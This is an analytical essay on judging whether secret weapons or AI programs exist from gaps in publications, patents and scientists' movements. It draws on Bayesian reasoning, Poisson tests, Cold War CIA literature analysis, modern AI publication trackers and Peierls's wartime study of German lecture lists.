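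Nobody can look up most of these probabilities. Strevens gives the example of fossil hunters searching for a species intermediate between two others. They certainly won't find its fossil if the species never existed, but if it did, their chances depend on where the animals lived, how many fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists will disagree about all of these.

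They can therefore agree that an empty dig counts against the species but not on how much, so they cannot say whether the species probably never existed or whether they haven't looked nearly hard enough. A discovery does not cause this problem, because only a species that existed can leave a fossil. Strevens therefore interprets the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. In weapons intelligence, likewise, a clear photograph of a centrifuge hall would convince analysts who disagree about almost everything else, but an unsuccessful search can leave each of them believing more or less what they did before.

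Duncan doubts that these judgments can be put into numbers. He argues that nobody can quantify a phrase like "would have mentioned", and that the judgment has to come from an expert who knows how reliable similar evidence has been. Watson and the police inspector accept what Holmes says about the dog because of his reputation. Such arguments probably do persuade people this way, which is a reason for caution. A senior analyst's reputation can stop colleagues from looking for another explanation of the silence, such as a drugged dog. But the expert's experience of how reliable the evidence has been is already a rough frequency. If the dog barked at 19 of the last 20 strangers, the expert can report that figure and others can check it.

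When there is no such record, a range is more honest than a single figure. Milstead recommends using the highest and lowest probabilities one could reasonably grant. Suppose the analyst in the worked example puts the probability of silence at 60 to 90 percent with a program and 20 to 50 percent without one. The likelihood ratio then lies between 1.2 and 4.5, and the probability of a program between about 12 and 33 percent. Even at the top of this range, the journals' silence alone does not make a program more likely than not.

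In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer criticises the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, yet they appeal to missing evidence. Brewer thinks this is legitimate because the absence gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses.

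Bayes' rule does not require a strong expectation, since even a small difference between the two probabilities provides a little evidence. But Brewer's account is still a good description of how best to use a silence in intelligence work. Empty journals and a 31 percent probability are a good reason to find out what a country's physicists are doing, but not enough to accuse it of building a bomb. Holmes treats the dog's silence the same way. It leads him to a suspect without proving guilt, and he then looks for better evidence.

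### What concealment does to the evidence

Stephens asks us to suppose that a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. The snow will now be smooth whether or not a bear has visited, so smooth snow is no longer evidence that none has. In another Holmes story, a man Holmes has been following says he saw nobody, and Holmes replies, "That is what you may expect to see when I follow you."

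Concealment can make finding nothing weaker evidence against a program, or no evidence at all. Suppose inspectors would find suspicious signs in 70 percent of countries with a carelessly hidden program and in 10 percent of countries with no program. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, which lowers a 10 percent probability of a program to just under 4 percent. If better concealment reduces the 70 percent to 20, the ratio is 80/90 and the probability falls only to 9 percent. If concealment makes signs no more common than in countries with no program, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent.

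An empty search can be evidence for a program only if countries with programs conceal so much that they look cleaner than innocent ones. Suppose suspicious signs turn up in 5 percent of countries with a program and 10 percent of countries without one. Finding nothing then raises the probability of a program from 10 to about 10.5 percent. By the same reasoning, finding suspicious signs should lower it from 10 to about 5 percent, which few people who say that a country looks too clean would accept.

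They have no choice, though, because under what Strevens calls the risk principle, any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. The probability before a search is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the original worked example, silence had a 26 percent chance and would raise the probability to 31 percent, while a normal record had a 74 percent chance and would lower it to 3 percent. The average is the 10 percent that the analyst started with. If she would go up to 20 percent on finding signs and up to 12 percent on finding none, her probability before the search must already have been higher than 10 percent.

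Analysts seldom commit to this contradiction openly and are more likely to reach it by changing the hypothesis after the search, from "there is a program" to "there is a program and it is superbly hidden". One safeguard is to give the superbly hidden program its own probability before the search. Suppose the analyst divides her 10 percent into 8 percent for a carelessly hidden program, which would show signs 70 percent of the time, and 2 percent for a superbly hidden one, which would show them 10 percent of the time, the same rate as for a country with no program. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of a carelessly hidden program falls from 8 to about 3 percent, while that of a superbly hidden one stays at about 2 percent. A program, if there is one, is now about twice as likely to be superbly hidden as she first thought, but the probability that there is any program has fallen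 by half, from 10 percent to about 5.

If an analyst gives a secret weapons program a 10 percent chance of existing, and assumes it would be hidden too well for inspectors to find, an empty search should leave her estimate at 10 percent. She can work that out before sending the inspectors. She may be right about the program, but unless she can name some other observation that would be less likely if it existed, she has no way to find out that she is wrong, and she can't cite the empty search as support.

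## Testing whether a publication record has gone quiet

The analyst in the worked example assumed that a country without a bomb program had a 20 percent chance of going quiet. If she has journals from earlier years, she can replace much of that guess with a count of how often topics have gone quiet before.

### Setting up the count

An analyst should choose the topic and the journals before looking at the years under suspicion. If she tests isotope separation because a colleague remarked that it had gone quiet, she already knows the result. The topic also has to be narrow enough for one program to noticeably change the number of papers. A bomb program could halve the number of papers on isotope separation without visibly changing the total for physics.

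The simplest way to find the papers is by keyword. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023), a study of forecasting collaborations between scientists, used 51 words and phrases chosen by specialists to pick out nuclear papers. Anyone can repeat such a search, but it misses papers whose authors use a new term or avoid a sensitive one. A citation network, which links papers through the work they cite, can catch some of those, but it requires reference lists that may be hard to get for a country's domestic journals. King's College London's *North Korean scientists chemical and biological weapons programmes* found that North Korean researchers had published most of their results in such journals.

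Next she lists the established authors, using only the baseline years, so that she can later check whether they left the subject or stopped publishing altogether. The forecasting study kept only authors with at least 20 papers between 2015 and 2021 in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. That filter would be a mistake for detecting silence, because it would remove a physicist who published four papers a year from 2015 to 2017, 12 in all, and then stopped when he joined a weapons laboratory. Authors chosen for their most productive years will also tend to publish less afterwards, so she should choose them from one set of years and measure their normal output in another.

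She then sets the baseline, preferably from about ten years of papers, and allows for publication delay. Suppose a topic normally yields 12 papers a year, journals take nine months to publish a submission, and all submissions stop on 1 January. About nine papers will still appear that year. A normal year has roughly a one in four chance of producing nine or fewer, so the total would look ordinary. She can avoid this problem by counting papers by submission date, where journals print it.

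Indexes add their own delay. Bagnall, in *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes*, a CIA article written after the launch of Sputnik, reports that professional abstracting services usually ran six to eighteen months behind the journals. Anyone counting their abstracts would have found fewer for the latest year in every subject.

### Testing the drop

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If a topic averages *m* papers a year, the probability of exactly *k* papers in one year is:

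e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). With an average of 12 papers a year, the probability of no papers is 0.0006 percent, of one paper 0.007 percent, of two 0.04 percent and of three 0.18 percent. The probability of three papers or fewer in a year is the sum of these, about 0.2 percent.

A drop this unlikely is weaker evidence when the analyst is watching many topics, as she usually is. If she watches 200 topics of this size, she should expect 200 × 0.0023, or about 0.46, such drops by chance each year. That is about one false alarm every two years, even if nobody is hiding anything. When she reports a drop, she should therefore also report how many topics she was watching.

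The same threshold, three or fewer papers in a year, misses most partial drops. If a program recruits half the authors and the average falls from twelve papers a year to six, the probability of three or fewer is only 15 percent, so the analyst would miss the change in 85 years out of 100. Drops are harder still to detect in small topics. Even when nothing has changed, a topic that averages three papers a year has a 5 percent chance of having none in a given year, though only a 0.25 percent chance of having none two years in a row.

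An analyst can detect a slow decline by comparing the total for several years with a fixed baseline. Suppose the annual count of papers falls from 12 to 10, then 8, then 6. Compared with the year before, a drop at least as large as each of these would happen by chance about one time in three. But the last three years together produced 24 papers, where 36 would be normal, and the probability of a total that low is about 2 percent. An analyst who updated the baseline every year would miss this. However, subjects that go out of fashion also fade slowly, so a sudden stop is usually better evidence of a deliberate decision.

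### Why real counts vary more

Papers do not appear independently. One experiment may lead to two or three, a conference may put a dozen into one issue, and a laboratory may publish nothing while it rebuilds its equipment. Suppose the 12 papers a year come from an average of six projects, each of which produces two papers. The count is then three or fewer only in a year with at most one project, which has a probability of 1.7 percent. Across 200 topics, this means three or four false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

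The baseline is also uncertain. An average of 12 papers a year over five years could come from a topic whose true rate is nine or ten. If the true rate is nine, the probability of three or fewer papers in a year is 2 percent, nine times the original figure.

The record is therefore a better guide than the model. With ten earlier years for 200 topics, the analyst has 2,000 yearly counts and can check how many fell to a quarter of their topic's normal level. If 60 did, the frequency is 3 percent. This figure includes dead ends and budget cuts as well as chance, so she can use it in the likelihood ratio as the probability of silence without a program. In the worked example, replacing 20 percent with 3 percent would have raised the probability of a program from 31 to about 75 percent. The figure is valid only if few of the 200 topics had secret programs of their own and the year under suspicion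 resembles the earlier ones, so it would not apply to a year in which a war began.

### Looking for innocent explanations

A low probability under the Poisson model makes chance an unlikely explanation for the drop in papers, but either a secret program or a cut in the physics budget could have caused it. To tell which, the analyst has to find out what else changed.

If the topic was a dead end, papers on it should decline in other countries too, perhaps after a few disappointing results. If the world's output has halved, she should expect six papers rather than twelve, and three would not be surprising. If a new subject has become fashionable, the authors on her list should be publishing on that instead. This is the main reason to follow authors as well as count papers, although a scientist who moves to a new subject may be using that subject as cover. Lost funding usually reduces a laboratory's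 output in every subject it works on, including those with no military use.

When physicists stop publishing, other war work is the hardest explanation to distinguish from a secret weapons program. By 1942, war work had stopped fission papers from appearing in Soviet journals. An analyst needs evidence from outside the journals to tell whether the physicists are building a bomb or doing something else, such as improving mine detectors.

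A change in the database can look like any of these. If an index stops covering a journal, every topic in that journal appears to go quiet at once, which is easy to check. A growing database is more misleading because it can hide a real drop in publications.

### How the CIA read Soviet journals

Bagnall reports that American intelligence could obtain 87 Soviet scientific journals in 1952, 165 in 1954 and 328 by 1956, because the Soviet government was releasing more of them. If a topic had 12 papers in the 1952 journals and the added journals covered it equally well, it would have had about 45 in 1956, even if no more research was being done. A topic that still had 12 papers in 1956 would have lost almost three-quarters of its share of the available literature, although its yearly count had stayed the same.

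In August 1947 the CIA began abstracting every Soviet journal article it could get and translating some in full. In those years the journals contained a surprising amount about research in progress but almost nothing about its technical uses. By 1956 information on atomic energy, guided missiles and electronics was beginning to appear. An analyst who assumed that Soviet work on a subject began with the first papers on it could have dated the start years too late.

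As the volume grew, the Air Force went on abstracting whole journals, eventually 137 of them. In April 1956 the CIA instead began screening all Soviet bloc scientific literature for a twice-monthly digest of research of high intelligence priority and news of scientists and institutions. Bagnall estimated that translating everything would have meant 1.5 million pages a year and cost more than $6 million, and thought the result would have been almost impossible to analyse.

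A digest of interesting papers is poorly suited to finding gaps in publication because it leaves out the ordinary papers that make up a baseline. The Library of Congress's monthly index was more suitable because it listed every Soviet article and book the library received. Bagnall also describes an interdepartmental committee that monitored changes in what the Soviets released. An analyst would need that information to avoid mistaking a change in release policy for a change in research.

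Readers could also miss what the journals did print. *Radio*, a Soviet magazine, published the frequencies of Sputnik's transmitters a few months before the 1957 launch. According to *Soviet Communications*, a declassified article from the National Security Agency, the Americans failed to act on the announcement and perhaps never noticed it. They expected signals at 108 megahertz, the frequency agreed for an international research program, but Sputnik transmitted at 20 and 40.

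The CIA's search for Soviet biological weapons is the clearest Cold War case of analysts looking for gaps in the published record. *The Enigma of Soviet BW* (Lexow and Hoptman, 1965) describes how they looked for technical publications that seemed to have been censored and for biomedical studies that did not fit Soviet public health needs. They had assumed that the Soviet Union would match the large American program, but found only signs of defensive work. At first they attributed the lack of offensive evidence to good security and censorship. Later they reasoned that an advanced weapons program should have come to light by then, as the Soviet nuclear and chemical programs had, and estimates shifted towards limited activity.

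The analysts thus drew opposite conclusions from much the same empty record. They had no measure of how well the Soviets could censor biology, and the programs they used for comparison had all been discovered. The Soviet Union did have a secret program, which Boris Yeltsin confirmed to American officials in the early 1990s, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). It expanded greatly in the 1970s, so calling the program "limited" was a less serious error in 1965 than it would have been a decade later.

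One part of the search used a baseline well. Analysts suspected that Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea was a test site, and found very little about it in Soviet publications. Lexow and Hoptman gave this no weight, because little was known about any of the sea's other islands, including the largest, Barsa-Kelmes. Then the Soviets began to publish much more about the region. They occasionally mentioned some of the smaller islands, and the press described Barsa-Kelmes as a game preserve, but they still didn't mention Vozrozhdeniya. This absence was stronger evidence than the first, because comparable islands were now being mentioned. Lexow and Hoptman noticed it but seem not to have let it affect their reappraisal. The island was in fact a testing ground for biological weapons.

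### Modern studies of nuclear literature

Researchers now have databases that Bagnall's colleagues lacked, but they have mostly looked for unusual papers, people and connections rather than gaps. *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (Kas, Khadka and colleagues, 2012) uses scientific networks to represent countries' nuclear weapons capabilities, relative positions and relations with one another. Such a network can show which countries are central to a field and whom they depend on. To detect silence, an analyst would have to build one for each year and test whether a country's links had disappeared.

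North Korea, whose weapons program is known, has received the most direct attention. *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (Pollack and LaFoy, 2018), a study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, collected papers that North Koreans wrote with foreign scientists between 1958 and April 2018. The MacArthur Foundation's *Scientific Collaboration May Help North Korea Evade Sanctions* puts the total at 1,304. China was by far the most common partner, followed by Germany. Michigan Public's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) reports that Pollack read the abstracts of hundreds of North Korean papers. At least 100 of the joint papers, or about 8 percent, had some identifiable military or dual use. They included work on uranium purification with Romanians in 1991 and 1992, and on special heavy vehicles with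 Chinese scientists between 2011 and 2016.

These papers are useful leads for officials enforcing sanctions, but the 8 percent figure means little unless the analyst knows how often a country with no weapons program would also publish on carbon composites and machine tools. The share also depends heavily on what the search covers. Researchers at King's College London searched more than 29,000 papers published inside North Korea for a narrower set of subjects, those related to chemical and biological weapons, and found 33 of potential interest, or about 0.1 percent. Most of the 33 came with no further information about their authors.

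Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have tried to automate parts of this work. Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues (2023) analysed 33,517 nuclear papers from 2000 to 2019 in *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment*. Their algorithm simulates how ideas on a given topic spread between authors and looks for the people whose ideas would spread furthest. This could supply the list of established authors for a silence test, since an influential author's disappearance is more telling than an occasional author's.

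Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*, tried to predict where an author's research was heading. They treated a sequence of papers as a path through a grid of topics. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour, to model the paths that led to a particular nuclear technology, and then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an author partway along a path was heading there. A later version, *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), used 29,196 records.

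Thomas and colleagues concluded that early detection was possible, but they tested the method on a civil nuclear activity, whose scientists had no reason to stop publishing. They also wanted more research on how overlapping paths affect the results. The overlap matters because research towards reactor fuel and research towards a bomb share many steps, and a secret program would probably stop its scientists from publishing the steps that differ.

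Forecasts of collaboration could help find unexpected partnerships, such as a metallurgist who starts writing with explosives specialists. A new partnership is easier to investigate than a gap, because an analyst can read the paper and ask its authors about it. But there are far more possible partnerships than topics. The forecasting study's Web of Science data covered about 6,700 authors, who could form more than 22 million pairs. Even if only one pair in 100,000 looked suspicious by chance, an analyst would have over 200 false alarms to examine.

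None of this work measured how often known secret programs produced a detectable drop in papers. Someone could test for a drop in programs whose starting dates historians know, run the same test on similar countries that had no program, and compare how often each group shows a drop. This would estimate the likelihood ratio, though from few cases.

### What inspectors do with the literature

The International Atomic Energy Agency now systematically collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its inspection work, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes. This use of papers does not depend on a gap in publication. For decades, the agency's inspectors concentrated on the sites and materials that governments declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how this changed after the discovery of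 Iraq's hidden program in 1991, which led to broader inspection powers in countries that accept them. The exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and of Iran's covert activities, then showed that the agency needed open sources as well.

Inspectors can also compare the papers with each government's declaration. If a paper describes uranium experiments at an institute that the declaration omits, the agency can ask the government to explain the discrepancy. The agency has much less to ask about when a paper is missing, because the government can answer that its scientists had nothing to publish that year.

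## Measuring national AI research from papers and patents

Several organisations publish counts of AI papers by country, which an analyst looking for a hidden AI effort can use as a baseline. The counts differ, so she has to choose between them. By one count China published about 46,000 AI papers in 2024, and by another 273,900.

### How the trackers count papers

The low figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report uses English-language computer science papers from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. Software identifies which papers are about AI by comparing each title and abstract with a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics. It found about 258,000 AI papers from 2024, of which 17.8 percent came from China, 11.1 percent from Europe, 7.6 percent from India and 7.3 percent from the United States.

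The high figure comes from a white paper by two Chinese institutions and the publisher Springer Nature. According to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), China's 273,900 papers were 29 percent of the world's total. That implies about 940,000 papers worldwide, more than three times Stanford's number. The white paper is about AI in science, so its count probably includes many papers that use AI to study something else.

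The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also looks beyond computer science. ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* combines five sources, including OpenAlex, into records of more than 280 million articles. To find AI papers, ETO trained a model on arXiv preprints, which authors tag by subject, and ran it on all articles since 2010 with an English title or abstract. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 459,932 AI articles with an author in China and 261,681 with one in the United States.

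The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counts only the 10 percent of papers that other researchers cite most, and totals them over five years. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* reports that by this measure China led in 69 of 74 technologies in 2021 to 2025, up from 66 in the previous edition. Natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, was one of the three in which China took the lead from the United States. But a five-year total is a poor way to detect a sudden halt in publishing. If an institute with steady output stopped publishing at the start of 2025, it would still have four-fifths of its usual total for 2021 to 2025.

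| Source | What it counts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | English-language AI papers in computer science | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| ETO | English-language AI papers in all fields | 2019–2024 | 25% | 14% |
| Yicai Global | AI publications in the white paper | 2024 | 29% | not reported |
| The Strategist | Most-cited 10% of papers in each of 74 technologies | 2021–2025 | first in 69 | first in at most 5 |

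Stanford and ETO count a paper once for each country where one of its authors has an institution. Hung (2025) instead used fractional counting, which splits the credit for a joint paper. He found that the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 percent in 2000 to less than 25 percent in 2025.

Missing addresses can distort the shares more than the counting rule does. Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3 percent of the 2024 papers to any country, and attributes the jump in that figure to a probable change in the metadata. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in the same year. Among papers with a known country, the United States had about 12 percent and China about 29 percent. An analyst who saw only the published decline might suspect that Americans had begun withholding papers, when the data may simply be missing the addresses for some of them.

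Topic boundaries are also uncertain, especially for small topics. When ETO had two people label the same 256 articles as relevant or irrelevant to AI safety, they agreed on 75 percent. The model ETO then trained finds about 80 percent of the relevant papers, and about 27 percent of the papers it flags are irrelevant. A modest drop in the number of papers counted under such a topic could easily come from a change in authors' vocabulary or in the model.

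### What patents add and what they leave out

Patents might reveal work that never reaches a journal. Stanford HAI counts patents when they are granted, and found 131,121 AI patents worldwide for 2024, 74.2 percent of them Chinese and 12.1 percent American. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* treats all the documents about one invention as a single patent, with the date and country of the first application. ETO identifies AI patents by keywords and by the classification codes that some patent offices use.

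Inventors do not always file for patents in the country where they work. ETO notes that about half of the applications at the American patent office come from overseas, but many of those inventors will have filed at home first, and ETO counts those cases under the home country. ETO's *Country Activity Tracker* describes the first filing as generally a good proxy for the inventor's country.

Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the inventor first files it, so in October 2026 an analyst can see few applications first filed after April 2025. Grants often take years longer, so a fall in grants may reflect a decision inventors made long before.

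Chinese local governments have also paid people to file patents. Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated in 2015 that these subsidies had raised Chinese patent counts by more than 30 percent. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to phase out the subsidies by 2025, so if filings now fall, that is the first innocent explanation to check. Citation data suggest that many Chinese patents had little influence. In Stanford HAI's data, 44 percent of Chinese AI patents still had no citation from a later patent after ten years, compared with 19 percent of American ones. The comparison is less clear, though, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country.

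A government can also keep a patent application secret. In the United States, a secrecy order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, and roughly 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. The economist Daniel Gross studied their effects during the Second World War in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). The American patent office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, most heavily in fields important to the war effort, such as radar and electronics. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from filing abroad. The office lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended.

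Gross found that the secrecy orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made it harder for inventors to sell their work. A foreign analyst in 1943 would have struggled to notice any of this. The US patent office then published only granted patents, so she could not have distinguished an application under a secrecy order from one still waiting for an examiner. The loss of later inventions might have been easier to notice, but only after some years, and it would have looked much like an ordinary field where inventors were running out of ideas.

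### What a hidden effort would do to the counts

A covert AI project would probably not visibly change a national total. Suppose it recruits 200 researchers in China who would otherwise have published 400 papers a year together. Those papers would be less than 1 percent of China's total by Stanford's count and about 0.15 percent by the white paper's. By comparison, the world's output of AI papers grew by 6.3 percent in 2024. An analyst would have to examine individual topics, institutes or partnerships instead.

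If fewer papers appear on a single AI topic, an obvious innocent explanation is that researchers have moved to generative AI. Stanford HAI counts about 34,000 papers on generative AI for 2024, after several years of rapid growth, and some of the people who wrote them must have given up other subjects. There is no well-documented case of outsiders discovering a secret AI effort from a shift in research topics.

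Papers from military-linked institutes may list a false affiliation. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), Alex Joske of ASPI described Chinese military scientists who worked with foreign universities while claiming to come from institutions that did not exist. One such institution was the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, a cover for the engineering university of China's missile force. If its scientists switched to another cover name, the number of papers under the old name would fall to zero even though they were still publishing. There is no comparable case in which a fall in a military institute's AI papers exposed a secret program.

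Foreign co-authors are easier to track because they leave a record in two countries. Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). That total provides a baseline but doesn't show a decline. Across all the sciences, the number of joint Chinese and American papers fell early in the 2020s. By then American prosecutors had investigated academics over their ties to China and the pandemic had stopped most travel, which could explain the drop without a secret program in either country.

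The counting rule can exaggerate such a split. Suppose Chinese and American teams write 1,000 papers together, then stop collaborating and write 500 each. Under Stanford's and ETO's rule, each country's total falls from 1,000 to 500. With fractional counting, it stays at 500, because each country got only half the credit for each joint paper.

Chinese supercomputers are the best-documented case of withdrawal. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year, using results that their owners choose to submit. China had 226 machines on it in June 2020 but only 63 in November 2024. Around 2021, after the United States had put several Chinese supercomputing centres under export restrictions, foreign experts learned that China had two machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second, neither of which appeared on the list. But researchers were still publishing results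 from one of them, and in 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for a simulation run on it.

China stopped submitting machines abruptly, but its count fell slowly because a machine stays on the list until 500 faster ones push it off. An analyst would have noticed the change sooner by counting new Chinese entries in each edition. The withdrawal showed only that China wanted to reveal less about its computers, perhaps to avoid further sanctions. An analyst could not have used it to identify a secret AI project, because a weather-forecasting centre would also have stopped submitting.

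### When the source itself closes

In March 2023 China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, told foreign subscribers that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks from 1 April. Foreign users also lost access to some Chinese company records around that time. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had acted partly because American think tanks, including CSET, were using such sources to study Chinese technology.

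The trackers have since had to change what they count. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* once used CNKI as a source. ETO, which now maintains the tracker's data, reports that it and many other organisations outside China can no longer access the Chinese sources that earlier versions covered better. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes the CSET figures, now covers only papers with an English title or abstract. A Chinese institute that kept publishing at home but without English titles or abstracts would seem to have stopped publishing.

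When a database loses a source, it can show a large drop in publications that never happened. OpenAlex shows China's output rising to match America's in 2011 and then falling steeply until 2016, years before the restrictions. Zheng, Miao and colleagues investigated the drop in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025). They found steady growth in two commercial indexes, Web of Science and Scopus. They then examined 301 institutions listed as Chinese that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016. The 50 largest were all in China, which ruled out the possibility that OpenAlex had listed foreign institutions as Chinese and later corrected the mistake.

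The collapse came from a drop in papers from CNKI, which supplied 60 to 70 percent of OpenAlex's Chinese papers from 2003 to 2011 but only 1.6 percent by 2016. When Zheng and colleagues removed the CNKI papers from every year, the collapse disappeared. An analyst who searched OpenAlex for institutes that had stopped publishing would have found 301 apparent cases. OpenAlex also recorded only the first author of some CNKI papers, so joint work could look like one person's.

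An analyst can correct for the closures of 2023 in the same way, by recounting the earlier years using only the sources that remain available. Suppose a topic used to have 100 papers a year, 60 of them in sources she can still read. If she now finds 55, she should compare that with 60, not 100. The recount can't recover what the lost sources would have shown, so she would miss a program that affected only the other 40 papers.

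The database's closure is also an absence, but she can infer little about AI from it. Dissertations in every subject, including medieval poetry, became harder to obtain, and a government worried about foreign analysts might have closed the database whether or not it had a secret AI project.

### Why volume says little about the best systems

Even a perfect count of papers would measure the size of a research community better than the quality of its best systems. In Stanford HAI's figures, companies wrote 11.5 percent of AI papers in 2024 but produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. The research group Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances or historical importance. The United States produced 50 of the 2025 models and China produced 30, although the United States published far fewer papers. Companies can also withhold their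 most important results while publishing others.

Counting only highly cited papers helps somewhat, since it excludes most of the trivial ones. But ASPI's analysts say in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) that they measure research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology. A scholar quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* argues that papers do not necessarily lead to engineering skill or commercial success, citing advanced aircraft engines, where China ranks first in research.

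Paper and patent counts can also miss a strong system whose makers publish. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, is an example. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time on mathematics and programming tests. The release astonished many foreign observers, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day.

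DeepSeek's researchers had explained much of the work behind R1 before they released it. In February 2024 they published the training method they later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. In May they described a cheaper way to run large models. In December they published a report on V3, the model on which they built R1, and included the number of chips and the cost of V3's final training run.

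A national count could not have given much warning. If DeepSeek had published 20 papers in 2024, they would have made up less than 0.05 percent of China's total by Stanford's count. Most would also have been too new to collect many citations, and ETO warns that its data may be materially incomplete for the latest two years. A test for silence would also have found nothing, because DeepSeek was still publishing.

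The totals showed that China had very many AI researchers, which should have made a strong Chinese model less surprising. But anyone who wanted to know what DeepSeek could do had to read its reports, just as the Americans would have had to read *Radio* to learn Sputnik's frequencies.

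## Following scientists who move or drop out of sight

A secret project that employs 200 people hardly changes a national count of papers, but an observer who knows some of those people by name can check whether they are still at their usual posts. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, checked on scientists in Germany this way during the Second World War. In March 1940, he and Otto Frisch had written the first technical account of a practical atomic weapon, as the Nuclear Museum's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview* (1979) notes.

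### Peierls and the German lecture lists

In the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Rudolf Ernst Peierls* (1985), Peierls recalled that British intelligence officers had asked him, through a go-between, how they might discover what the Germans were doing about atomic energy. He suggested finding out whether the people most likely to be involved were away from their universities or had many visitors, and sent a list of names that began with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist. The officers found this peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving Britain. Peierls was horrified. The officers had made a bad inference from an absence, since a gap in the exit records was far more likely than Heisenberg spending the war in Britain unnoticed.

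Peierls decided to do his own intelligence work using publications. Every semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, a German physics journal, listed the physics lectures at every German university. He thought nobody could fake these lists, because people at a university would notice if the journal announced lectures by someone who wasn't giving them.

The lists showed nearly all German physicists in their normal places, lecturing on their normal subjects, but Heisenberg was not lecturing. A student at Leipzig, his university, had published what was obviously a thesis on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg, but thanked another professor for help. Heisenberg did give one formal lecture, in Vienna as Peierls remembered it, but it contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was up to something. He found more names, including Karl Wirtz, by noting who summarised papers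 on nuclear physics and isotope separation in a journal of abstracts. In the excerpt that the American Institute of Physics published, Peierls admits that he did not find everyone, but says his main impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

He was right. The historian Mark Walker, who interviewed him, concluded that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because officials and scientists believed nuclear weapons would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that historians generally thought the secretly recorded conversations of ten captured German physicists, including Heisenberg and Wirtz, confirmed this. "Mild" may be slightly too weak a word, though, because according to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a once-secret CIA article, the Germans came close to a self-sustaining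 chain reaction and tried several methods of separating isotopes, although none was near production.

The lists were good evidence against a large program but much weaker evidence against a small one. A crash program would have taken most nuclear physicists away full time and left obvious gaps in the timetable. In a small program, a professor could give his usual lectures and spend the rest of the week on uranium. The lists also left out people who did not teach, such as the staff of the Auer Company, which made the program's uranium metal. The German Army Ordnance Office took over the work in September 1939 and released drafted physicists from military service to do it, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. An observer looking only for departures from universities would have missed these men because they were returning from military service.

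### Why the same check would have failed on America

Peierls said that a similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, and "not only because of the atomic energy". His own lectures would have been missing, because he left Birmingham to work on the Manhattan Project in New York and Los Alamos. But many of the other missing physicists had gone to work on radar. The main American radar laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grew to several thousand people. Its founders named it the Radiation Laboratory partly to suggest nuclear physics, which in 1940 seemed to have no military use. A German agent who learned that nuclear physicists were leaving for a Radiation Laboratory could easily have concluded that they were building a bomb.

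Outsiders could thus have seen that the physicists had gone but not why, so the departures were weak evidence of a bomb program. Peierls had an easier task because the German physicists had stayed. Someone who is lecturing as usual can't be working full time on a bomb or on radar, so Peierls did not need to distinguish between the two.

### German specialists in the Soviet Union

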